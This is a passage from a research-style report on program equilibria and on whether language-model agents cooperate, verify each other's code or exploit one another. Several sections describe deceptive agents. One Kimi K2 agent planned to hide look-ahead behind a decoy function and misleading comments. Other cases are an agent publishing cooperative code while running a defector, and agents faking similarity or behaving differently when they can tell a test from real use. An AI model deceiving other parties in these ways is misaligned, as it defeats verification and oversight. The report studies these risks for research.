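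That paper also shows that Oesterheld's program and the proof-based programs cooperate with each other. A developer could make a change as large as replacing a proof search with a method that runs the opponent, and existing partners would still cooperate. PrudentBot would do so only if it accepted defection against DefectBot with probability 1 − ε. Oesterheld's program occasionally cooperates with DefectBot, so a PrudentBot that requires certain defection will defect against it.

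*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* adds that a program can run its opponent even when the opponent is a large neural network, about which it may be impossible to prove anything. But the method has trouble with more than two players. In a three-player game, each run starts 2 − 2ε others on average, so for small ε the number of runs explodes. The paper's solution gives all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program uses the list to decide how deep its chain goes, and makes the programs it runs start further along the list. This relies on the other programs reading the list in a similar way, so a release that changed the format could break cooperation even if the strategy stayed the same.

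### Does retraining preserve the rule?

A programmer can rewrite FairBot's code and check that the rule is still there. Retraining instead adjusts a very large number of weights, and if the model itself chooses the agent's moves, no line of code contains the rule.

If CliqueBot's comparison includes the weights, every retraining breaks recognition, even one that changes no behaviour. If it compares only the surrounding code and prompts, a retrained agent counts as an exact copy although it may play differently. CliqueBot's protection against imitators depends on identical programs playing identically, so a CliqueBot that ignores the weights can be exploited by accident.

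Judging behaviour avoids this problem but leaves open how much deviation to accept. In *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), a podcast interview, Oesterheld asks whether to always defect against a program that cooperates 95% of the time. He says researchers have no formal definition of the robustness they want, only a shared sense that harmless changes shouldn't matter.

FairBot always defects against such an opponent because it can't prove that the opponent will cooperate. Critch and colleagues describe a variant that looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. When two of these variants with q at 95% play each other, both cooperate at least 90% of the time.

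Programs that run their opponents respond in proportion to what they see, but small faults pile up. Suppose retraining makes each program defect by mistake with probability d whenever it should cooperate. One mistake anywhere in a chain of runs turns every later move into defection. Each program then cooperates with probability

c = (1 − d)ε / (1 − (1 − d)(1 − ε)).

| Chance of a mistake | Cooperation with ε = 5% | Cooperation with ε = 20% |
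|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 83% | 95% |
| 5% | 49% | 79% |

When ε is 5%, cooperation falls to about two thirds even if only one of the two programs has the 5% fault. A larger ε shortens the chains and limits the loss of cooperation, but it raises a DefectBot's payoff against the program from 1.2 to 1.8. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, which is also vulnerable to mistaken moves.

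So these programs keep their advantage over CliqueBot, their tolerance of rewriting, only if retraining leaves their behaviour almost exactly as it was. Records of which models descend from which don't show how often this happens. A developer could check by having the old and new versions play the same games before each release. It would take 299 games to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 1% of games, and almost 3,000 for one that occurs in 0.1%.

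## Can deployed agents read each other's code?

All five claims assume that agents can get each other's full code and that this is the code that runs, but test games show only how an agent behaved in those games.

### What an outsider can see

A program in the models is a single text. A deployed agent has several parts, and different companies often control them.

| Part | What it determines | Who can usually see it |
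|---|---|---|
| Model weights | how the model responds to any input | the model's developer, or everyone if the weights are open |
| Surrounding code | what the model is shown, which tools it can call, when it must ask a person | the company that sells the agent |
| Prompts | the agent's instructions for this task and this user | the seller and the customer, each seeing their own |
| Tools and data | what comes back when the agent looks something up or acts | many outside providers |

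Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that two agents are exact copies only if they share the same base model, surrounding code, prompt and even quantization (the precision at which the weights are stored).

At the end of 2025, 23 of the 30 prominent agents that Staufer and colleagues documented were entirely closed. The other seven, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, published the code surrounding the model. Nine of the 30 let users choose among models from several providers, so the code alone may not reveal which model is running.

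Sometimes no single company has an agent's full source to publish. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, combine OpenAI's models, HubSpot's surrounding code, and prompt templates that customers fill in. Customers can't inspect the models, and HubSpot can't foresee everything customers will use the agents for.

Websites often can't even identify the agents they deal with. Of the 30 agents, only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically, which lets a site confirm where a request came from but doesn't reveal the agent's prompt. Six agents presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser.

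### Why visible weights don't reveal behaviour

Anyone can download and run a model with open weights, but nobody can read a rule off the weights as they can from FairBot's code. Duclaux and colleagues expect that moving from their small programs to large neural networks will need tools from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

Neural networks are also poorly suited to reading each other's weights. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, point out that when two networks do this, at least one must take an input no smaller than itself. Most successful networks are far larger than their inputs, and the researchers knew of no general-purpose network that had learned to play by reading another's weights.

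An opponent could run the weights instead of reading them, but the result depends on the prompt, which is usually private. Suppose an owner can change the prompt to make the agent defect without changing anything the other side can see. The other agent goes on cooperating, so the owner gets 5 instead of 3, and mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if both players can always change their program's move without changing what the opponent observes, pure program equilibria can produce only the outcomes of the original game's pure equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection.

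The same result limits what testing can do. An agent that behaves well on every test input may behave differently on all other inputs, and Duclaux and colleagues conclude that tests deter cheating only if the agent can't tell a test from a real encounter.

### Is the published code the code that runs?

An agent could also publish FairBot's code but run DefectBot's. Suppose other agents check for this and catch the fake with probability v. The fake earns 5 when they miss it and 1 when they catch it, for an average of 5 − 4v. Honest FairBots earn 3 from each other, so the fake spreads unless the other agents catch it at least half the time. Without any check, Claim 2 (defence) fails.

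*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to make such promises credible. One is a cryptographic proof that a particular program produced a particular output, which others can check without rerunning the program. In 2023, these proofs could handle neural networks up to about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and made them 10 to 20 times slower to run. Today's agents use far larger models, though the proofs may also take less computation now.

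The alternative, which was more common in practice, is to monitor agents and punish cheating afterwards. A fake gains 2 per encounter, so if monitors catch a fraction v of fakes, the fine must exceed 2/v, which is 20 when they catch one in ten. Sun and colleagues warn that this approach fails when a single deal can be worth so much that the gain exceeds any fine the agent can pay. They cite a $20 million loss of this kind.

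Secure hardware offers a third route. Some processors can sign a fingerprint of the software they have loaded, and the signature is as trustworthy as the chip's manufacturer.

Fingerprints would suit CliqueBot well because two companies could compare fingerprints of their complete agents while keeping the contents private. Even closed agents could then form a clique. FairBot needs the contents, which owners may refuse to expose for commercial reasons. Sun and colleagues expect these owners to ask a trusted intermediary to vouch for their agents. But an owner could bribe the intermediary, and no single agent on the other side could prove that the intermediary had lied.

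### Cooperation with partial information

Agents may still have some information about each other, such as the model family. To test how much information a program needs, Duclaux and colleagues repeated their replicator experiment with the same eight programs but gave them less.

Instead of its opponent's code, each program receives a list of probabilities, one for each of the eight programs that the opponent might be. The list is most concentrated on the true opponent and on programs close to it. If d is the distance between the true opponent and another program, that program's probability is proportional to e^(−d/T), where a smaller T gives a sharper signal. The researchers measured distance in two ways:

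- Behavioural distance is the number of opponents, out of the eight, against which two programs make different moves. DupocBot and TitForTatBot differ against two, and DupocBot and DefectBot against three.
- Syntactic distance is the number of edits that turn one program's code into the other's, divided by the length of the longer one. (The edits apply to the code's tree structure, not its raw text.)

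To compare the two kinds of signal, they defined transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes on average. Transparency is 0 when the signal contains no information about the opponent's identity and 1 when the signal always identifies the opponent.

Each program then applies its usual rule to every possible opponent on the list, and cooperates if those it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α, the caution threshold. With no information, for example, each program on the list has a probability of 1/8. DupocBot would cooperate with three of them (CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and itself), so the total is 37.5%, and it defects if α is higher.

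At each caution threshold in the table, a fully cooperative equilibrium first appeared at some level of transparency and remained at every higher level.

| Caution threshold | Transparency needed, behavioural signal | Transparency needed, syntactic signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At or above the same levels, every simulated population reached full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of transparency with the behavioural signal: 0.03 for a caution of 0.7, 0.13 to 0.15 for 0.8, and 0.34 to 0.37 for 0.9. In those ranges, the shares of CupodBot, DupocBot, EBot and TitForTatBot cycled without settling, and about a fifth of meetings ended in mutual cooperation.

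So Claim 5 (destination) doesn't need full transparency, at least with these eight programs. The single cut-off depends on the assumption that the proofs needed in certain pairings are too long to find. If they can be found, populations still reach full cooperation at high transparency, but at the higher caution levels cooperative equilibria also appear in separate bands of low transparency.

A more serious limit is that nobody in the experiment tries to deceive. A designer could copy DupocBot and change one constant so that the copy always defects, and the two programs would be almost identical by the syntactic measure. If the impostor isn't on the list of possibilities, DupocBot identifies it as a copy of itself and cooperates. If it is on the list, a signal about either program splits the probability between them, so a cautious DupocBot may defect even against a real copy.

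Honest mistakes do much less damage. Suppose a conditional cooperator misreads each opponent with probability e, so that it sometimes defects against its own kind or cooperates with a DefectBot. Two of these programs average 3 − e − e² when they meet, while a DefectBot gets 1 + 4e against them, so it can't invade as long as e is below about 37%. Claim 2 therefore holds even with quite poor information. Claim 1 (entry) is weakened more, because a rare cooperator meets mostly defectors and sometimes cooperates with one by mistake, so it can spread only above a minimum share of the population.

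| Chance of misreading an opponent | Share above which conditional cooperators grow |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 6.3% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 30% | 42% |

### Cooperating with similar agents

Oesterheld and colleagues reduce the information further, to one number that measures how different two programs are. In their simplest example, each player submits only a threshold, and the player's program cooperates if the measured difference is no greater than it. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

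If both players choose a threshold of 1, their programs always cooperate. A player who lowers their threshold to 0.9 defects 20% of the time, but the gap between the thresholds also makes the opponent defect 10% of the time, so the player's average payoff falls to 2.9. When the reward for exploiting a cooperator is 5, as in the other examples, the same change instead raises the player's average payoff to about 3.08. With that reward, the highest threshold at which neither player wants to deviate is two thirds, and the two programs cooperate only two thirds of the time.

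This kind of cooperation also excludes outsiders, which is a mild version of Claim 4 (exclusion). With the original payoff of 4, any shared threshold between 0 and 1 is a strict equilibrium. In a population that uses 0.5, everyone averages 2, while a newcomer with the more generous threshold of 1 gets only 0.5, because the residents see it as too different.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a single number, if it measures the difference between players suitably, can support every outcome that gives each player more than their threat point. These are essentially the same outcomes that full transparency can support. The researchers also trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −5. When the networks took turns learning the best response to each other, they generally ended in mutual defection.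 When the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents, 26 of 28 pairs settled into partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.8.

The training had to start this way because an agent benefits from cooperating with similar opponents only if they do the same. A lone CliqueBot has the same problem in Claim 1.

#### A test on language models

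Kundu and colleagues gave nine language models a score for how similar their opponent was to them, from 0% to 100%, and asked each for a move in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, ten times at each level. Without a score, every model but the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, switching somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected whatever the score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but never at 100%.

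Kundu and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the similarity score as the probability b that the opponent will make the same change of move. With payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, an agent that switches from cooperation to defection expects 5 − 4b, which is worse than 3 when b is above one half. An agent that switches from defection to cooperation expects 3b, which is better than 1 when b is above one third. CooperateBot faced the same two thresholds under assortment, but there they applied to who actually met whom, not to a score that an agent is told.

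The similarity scores given to the models often deserved little trust. When Kundu and colleagues told five models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored it. In another test, the models rated each other's similarity from their answers and reasoning on standard benchmarks. These ratings were high throughout, even on hard exam questions where the models' answers agreed much less.

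This makes similarity scores easy to exploit. A defector could answer personality and moral questions as everyone else does, receive a high score and then defect. If nothing else distinguishes it, it earns 5 from each cooperator and can invade whatever its starting share of the population, as imitators invaded populations using the secret handshake. A score protects cooperators only if it measures how the other agent behaves in the game they are about to play.

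### Smart contracts

Some deployed programs have public code that runs as published. Smart contracts, for example, are programs stored on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together. On the Ethereum blockchain, anyone can read a contract's compiled code, and the computers in the network all run it and check that they agree on the result.

Copying is very common on Ethereum. *Characterizing Code Clones in the Ethereum Smart Contract Ecosystem* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2019) covers 10 million contracts and reports that over 96% had duplicates. People also copy successful designs. The same study identified 73 plagiarised apps, which cost the original creators about a third of the originals' market volume.

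But much of the duplication has little to do with payoff. *Checking Smart Contracts with Structural Code Embedding* (2020) reports that 68% of 22,725 contracts contained code for ERC20, a common standard for digital tokens. *Mining Domain Models in Ethereum DApps using Code Cloning* (2022) suggests that duplication also arises because developers can't edit a contract once it is on the blockchain. They publish a new one even for a minor change, and the old version remains. A count of copies is therefore a poor guide to which contracts succeed, as it was for models on Hugging Face.

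Payoff matters much more when bots copy transactions, the instructions that users send to contracts. Everyone can see a transaction before the network confirms it, so a bot can copy a profitable one, replace the sender's account with its own and arrange for its copy to go first. *Frontrunner Jones and the Raiders of the Dark Forest* (2021) notes that such bots are simple and that example code for them is easy to find. *The Blockchain Imitation Game* (Qin, Livshits and colleagues, 2023) presents a general tool for this and estimates that it could have earned $149 million on Ethereum in the year to July 2022.

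This copying is faster than any imitation in the replicator model, and it hurts the agent being copied. A bot that copies a transaction takes the original sender's profit, whereas an owner who copies FairBot gives the existing FairBots another partner. Publishing code is similarly risky for any agent whose earnings depend on a method that others can copy. This gives owners a reason to keep their code private, which the models leave out.

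#### Do contracts check each other's code?

The cloning studies measure how similar contracts are, not how they respond to each other, so they don't show whether any contract behaves like CliqueBot. A contract could do so, because Ethereum has instructions that let it fetch another contract's code or a hash of that code, and it could compare the hash with its own. FairBot would be much harder to implement, because users pay for every step a contract runs and a proof search takes a great many steps.

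Contracts with matching fingerprints can still behave differently. A contract's moves can depend on stored data, and it can pass its work to another contract at an address the owner can change. Those settings are public on a blockchain, but an AI agent's prompt, which has a similar role, is usually private.

Contracts may also have less need for conditional cooperation. A single transaction can ensure that either both sides of an exchange happen or neither does, so a trader can't take the payment and keep the goods. Contracts also usually interact through standards like ERC20, which specify the functions a contract offers, without examining each other's code. Agents seem to be moving the same way, since 20 of the 30 that Staufer and colleagues documented support the Model Context Protocol for connecting to tools.

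Smart contracts show that programs can be public and run as published on a large scale, so Tennenholtz's game realistically describes some software. They are much weaker evidence about agents built on language models, which are far larger, vary their answers and take private instructions. An agent could still put its cooperation rule in a contract and leave the rest of its work to the model, and Sun and colleagues call for research that builds cooperative AI on such blockchain commitments. Other agents could then read the rule and rely on it, but only for what the contract controls. The contract could hold back a payment until both sides had paid, but it couldn't detect whether an agent had done careless work or passed on a secret.

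## Do the models predict how language-model agents behave?

Outsiders rarely see the payoffs deployed agents get from each other, but researchers can build a small population of language-model agents, record every payoff and work out which kinds of agent would spread. Most of these experiments use the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the same two players meet repeatedly. Programs can read each other's code in only one of the experiments.

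### Can language models read a strategy?

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) first tested whether a language model can predict a program's behavior from its code. The benchmark, SPARC, contains 239 human-written strategies for the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. For each one, the language model had to predict whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the program to get the right answer.

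A language model could do well just by recognising names like "TitForTat", so the researchers also tested versions without comments or the original class names, and versions in which random text replaced nearly every name.

| Language model | Original code | Without comments and class names | Names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
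| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

Scrambling the names lowered the best models' accuracy by only a few points, so they were mostly following the logic of the code. Accuracy was lower on the 85 strategies that use randomness. These language models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

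SPARC tests whether models can determine the same fact that TitForTatBot finds by running its opponent against CooperateBot. An agent that used o4-mini to read its opponents could therefore play TitForTatBot's rule with an error rate of about 12%. If conditional cooperators misread opponents at random at that rate, they can grow among defectors once they make up about 8% of the population. But the errors wouldn't be random, because if one copy of a language model misreads a program, other copies probably will too. A designer could search for such a program and then release it.

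### Programs that keep changing

In their next experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had pairs of agents write programs to play each other. All the agents ran on the language model Kimi K2 and differed only in the objective in their prompt:

- Payoff maximisers were to get the highest score they could.
- Cooperative agents were to do the same while cooperating wherever possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent, though they could defend themselves.
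- Deceptive agents could mislead the opponent wherever it paid, including through the way their code looked.

The researchers ran ten contests of ten rounds for each pairing. In every round, each agent looked at its opponent's previous program and the results so far, wrote a plan in English and turned it into code. The two programs then played a ten-move game, and each received the other's current code as an input.

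The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which a red player and a blue player move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin was their colour. Players cooperate by taking only coins of their own colour.

The researchers found that the programs' use of their opponents' code peaked in the first round and then dropped sharply in both games, as the programs came to rely on the moves they observed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler, because the agents settled on variants of tit for tat. Programs for the Coin Game became more complex.

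The agents were still reacting to each other's code between rounds. From the second round onwards, GPT-4o compared each program with the opponent's previous one and classed only 9.9% as independent developments. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences, while deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation.

FairBot reads its opponent's code during play, so it responds to the program it is facing. Kimi K2's later programs mostly didn't do this. The agent that wrote them behaved more like a designer who updates one round late, after studying a program that the opponent may already have replaced.

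All three kinds of agent generally did best against cooperative agents, but the exploitation was moderate, and deceptive agents didn't earn much more than their opponents. One deceptive agent in the Coin Game planned to hide a one-move look-ahead behind a decoy function and misleading comments. The program it wrote looks ahead but contains neither the decoy nor the comments.

In a separate test, DeepSeek-V3 wrote pairs of programs that were meant to cooperate with programs whose code was similar to their own. It wrote the two programs in each pair independently, and they cooperated in 85.5% of moves. However, the prompt suggested tit for tat as a fallback when the code comparison was inconclusive, so it is unclear how much the comparison contributed to the cooperation.

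### Is an objective a type?

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then averaged each objective's payoffs against each of the others and put the resulting table into the replicator equation. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers take over. In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one are both stable, so the outcome depends on the starting mix. An all-deceptive population might still cooperate often, since its prompt allows deception only when it benefits the agent.

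Agents with the same objective don't meet the assumption that copies play alike, because they can write different programs, and each rewrites its program in response to its opponent. It still makes sense to count objectives, because they are what people would copy. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, assume that users can tell each other which language model and instructions they use, but usually don't know the strategy their agent follows.

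However, the payoffs may depend on which other agents are present. Suppose two cooperative agents earn 3 from each other. A deceptive agent earns 4 from a cooperative agent that hasn't prepared for it and 2 from one that has. In a ten-round contest between the same two agents, the cooperative agent is unprepared in only one round, so the deceptive agent averages (4 + 9 × 2)/10 = 2.2. Under a payoff table built from such contests, deceptive agents can't invade, because 2.2 is less than 3.

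In a population, a cooperative agent meets a different opponent each time and prepares for the kind it met last. If a share d of the population is deceptive, a deceptive agent finds it prepared with probability d and earns an average of 4 − 2d from it. This is nearly 4 when deceptive agents are rare, so they do invade. These numbers are made up, but they show how payoffs measured between fixed pairs can lead to a wrong prediction about the direction of an invasion. A better experiment would let the agents rewrite their programs inside mixed populations.

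### What happens when the stakes change

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number changes only the speed of the replicator equation, but it has a real effect in a small population where luck matters. A common rule for such populations is that an agent earning π₁ copies one earning π₂ with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βλ(π₂ − π₁))),

where λ is the number that multiplies the payoffs and β sets how strongly people respond to payoff differences. With β at 0.1 and an original payoff gap of 4, the probability is 50.1% when λ is 0.01, 60% when λ is 1 and 98% when λ is 10. Small stakes leave the result mostly to chance, while large stakes let the type that earns more take over.

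*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compared this theory with the behavior of five language models. The study ran 10,000 ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas between copies of the same language model, at ten payoff scales between 0.01 and 1,000 and with prompts in five languages. A perfectly rational player who cared only about the stated payoffs would behave the same way at every scale, but none of the five language models did.

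| Language model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

For the evolutionary baseline, Han and colleagues simulated 100 players who chose among always cooperating, always defecting, tit for tat and a rule that repeats a move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Higher stakes favoured constant defection until it took over almost completely. The language models, averaged together, shifted away from constant defection as the stakes rose. At scales of 0.25 and above, 26% to 31% of their games looked most like constant defection, compared with 45% to 100% in the baseline. GPT and Grok account for most of this difference, and Qwen became slightly less cooperative as the stakes rose.

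The evolutionary baseline describes players who copy successful strategies, but the language-model games involved no copying, so the gap between the baseline and the games isn't a failed prediction of the model. Han and colleagues themselves call the gap descriptive. To test the model, they would have to let owners switch between agents at each payoff scale.

The results weaken the assumption that a type has a fixed row in the payoff table. Grok mostly defected at the smallest scales and mostly cooperated at ordinary ones, so a table measured in dollars might not hold in an application that states prices in thousandths of a dollar.

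The agents' prompts were also an unreliable guide to their behavior. Each prompt described the agent as either cooperative or selfish. At every scale, Qwen and Grok cooperated more when described as selfish, while Claude and Gemini did so only at the two smallest scales. Agents described as cooperative therefore won't necessarily cooperate.

### Populations of cooperative and aggressive agents

Another group of studies has language models write complete strategies in advance. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) introduced a set-up in which a language model writes strategies with an aggressive, a cooperative or a neutral attitude. The attitudes then compete in a population of fixed size. At each step, the simulation copies one agent, favouring higher earners, and removes another at random. This repeats until only one attitude is left, and an attitude that disappears can't return.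 If payoffs made no difference, each attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated this in May with four newer language models. Each wrote 25 strategies for every attitude under three styles of prompt. The populations had 12 agents, and each condition ran 500 times. In some conditions, every move had a 10% chance of being reversed. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over with the plainest prompt, and it includes the original results for two older models.

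| Language model | 4 of 12 start aggressive | 8 of 12 start aggressive | 8 of 12, with reversed moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| If payoffs made no difference | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4o (older) | 14% | 66% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 22% | 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (older) | 4% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 36% | 63% |

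The newer GPT and Claude models resisted an aggressive majority better than the older ones, at least when no moves were reversed. This resembles Claim 1 (entry), since a minority of conditional cooperators often displaced a majority of defectors. But these programs recognise each other by their moves over 1,000 rounds, whereas CliqueBot and FairBot recognise a partner before the first move. Reversed moves damage recognition based on play, and they removed most of the newer models' advantage.

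In Zúñiga Bolívar's main result, the cooperative attitude won more often than either rival in 10 of the 12 combinations of language model and prompt when all three attitudes started with equal shares. That count is weak evidence about cooperation, because the neutral strategies often cooperate as much as the cooperative ones. With the plain prompt, Claude's cooperative and neutral strategies cooperated with each other in about 99% of moves, and each of the two attitudes won 49% of runs. Chance mostly decides which of them wins, as it does with FairBot and CooperateBot in Claim 3 (erosion).

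Changing the prompt made a larger difference than most changes of language model. When Zúñiga Bolívar asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to criticise and improve its own strategies, the aggressive attitude's success rose from 2% to 23% when the attitudes started out equally common, and from 12% to 59% when the aggressive one began in the majority. The revisions had made the aggressive strategies almost as profitable as the cooperative ones.

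Each company's model also translated its own strategies from English into code, so some of the differences between companies could come from coding. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, removed this problem by having GPT-5.4 Mini translate all the strategies of four Chinese models. The share of runs won by the aggressive attitude from an equal start still ranged from 1% (Qwen3-Max) to 9% (DeepSeek V4 Pro). The cooperative attitude led in 6 of 12 combinations with this translator and in 9 with a different one. The translator is therefore part of the agent design, since replacing it can change the outcome even when the strategies stay the same.

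### Tournaments between companies' models

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven tournaments that put language models from different companies in one population. Six of them started with 24 agents, two copies each of ten standard strategies, a Gemini model and an OpenAI model. Each game had a fixed probability of ending after every move, which the language models knew. Each tournament had five phases, and the population changed after each one.

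With payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, tit for tat can hold off constant defectors only if the chance of another move is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half. The results fit this threshold. When the chance of ending was 10% or 25%, cooperative strategies survived. When it was 75%, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in only 2% of moves and grew from 2 agents to 16. The other 8 agents were a version of tit for tat that starts by defecting. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96% of moves and died out by the third phase.

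The growth rule also shaped these outcomes. Payne and Alloui-Cros multiplied the number of agents of each type by the square of that type's score relative to the average, then rounded to whole agents. Two agents that score 10% above average become 2 × 1.21 = 2.42, which rounds back to two. With 200 agents, the same lead would produce 242. Rounding can therefore keep selection from changing a small population, and it may be why nothing changed in the tournament with the newer language models and a 25% chance of ending.

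In the seventh tournament, 20 agents competed in matches that had a 10% chance of ending after each round. Gemini grew from 4 agents to 6, Claude 3 Haiku grew from 4 to 5, and GPT-4o mini shrank to 3. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so small changes like these could be luck.

They describe Gemini as ruthless and OpenAI's models as trusting, and call these styles persistent, but the styles have changed in newer versions. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 language models in 38 games. Over four generations, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while that of Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. The newest Google models cooperated throughout repeated games but defected once the opponent could no longer punish them.

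Zúñiga Bolívar's May study still found GPT-5.4 Mini the most cooperative of its four models, but it measured strategies written on request rather than the models' own moves. A company's earlier models are a poor guide to how its next one will play, and different tests of current language models can rank the companies differently.

### From the laboratory to the market

Willis and colleagues come closest to studying a population of users. They simulated 512 users, each with an agent based on one of three language models and instructed to act either selfishly or for the group. Users compared results with a random peer and sometimes copied the peer's language model and instruction. In larger groups, selfish instructions came to dominate and overall payoffs were low.

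In one of their games, each player can keep 1 point or contribute it to a pot, which doubles and is shared equally. A contributor gets back half a point from their own contribution in a group of 4, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Players see only how many others contributed, so they can't retaliate against a particular free rider. Tit for tat's success in two-player games is therefore weak evidence about large groups of agents that share a resource.

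Willis and colleagues say their analysis shows which mixtures the population tends towards, but not how fast a real population would get there. It also leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching. Their copying rule is fairly weak, since a user copies a peer only 73% of the time even when the peer earned the highest possible payoff and the user earned the lowest.

In all these studies, the experimenters chose both the types and the growth rule. The experiments can fill in a payoff table, but they don't show how much payoffs affect what people copy. If buyers give payoffs little weight, as Anthropic's trading experiment suggests they might, a type that clearly does better in the laboratory could still lose in the market.

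The payoff table can also go out of date before selection has had much time to act. Developers replace language models so quickly that a population that takes months to respond to payoffs would be responding to agents they had already replaced.

Laboratory populations are more useful for comparing versions before a release. A developer could play a new agent against its predecessor and its main rivals, under several prompts, payoff scales and error rates, and check whether cooperation survives. Willis and colleagues propose two of their analyses as such tests. Testing the growth rule would require records of what deployed agents earned, which designs their owners switched to, and when. A marketplace that hosted the agents and processed their deals could collect all three.
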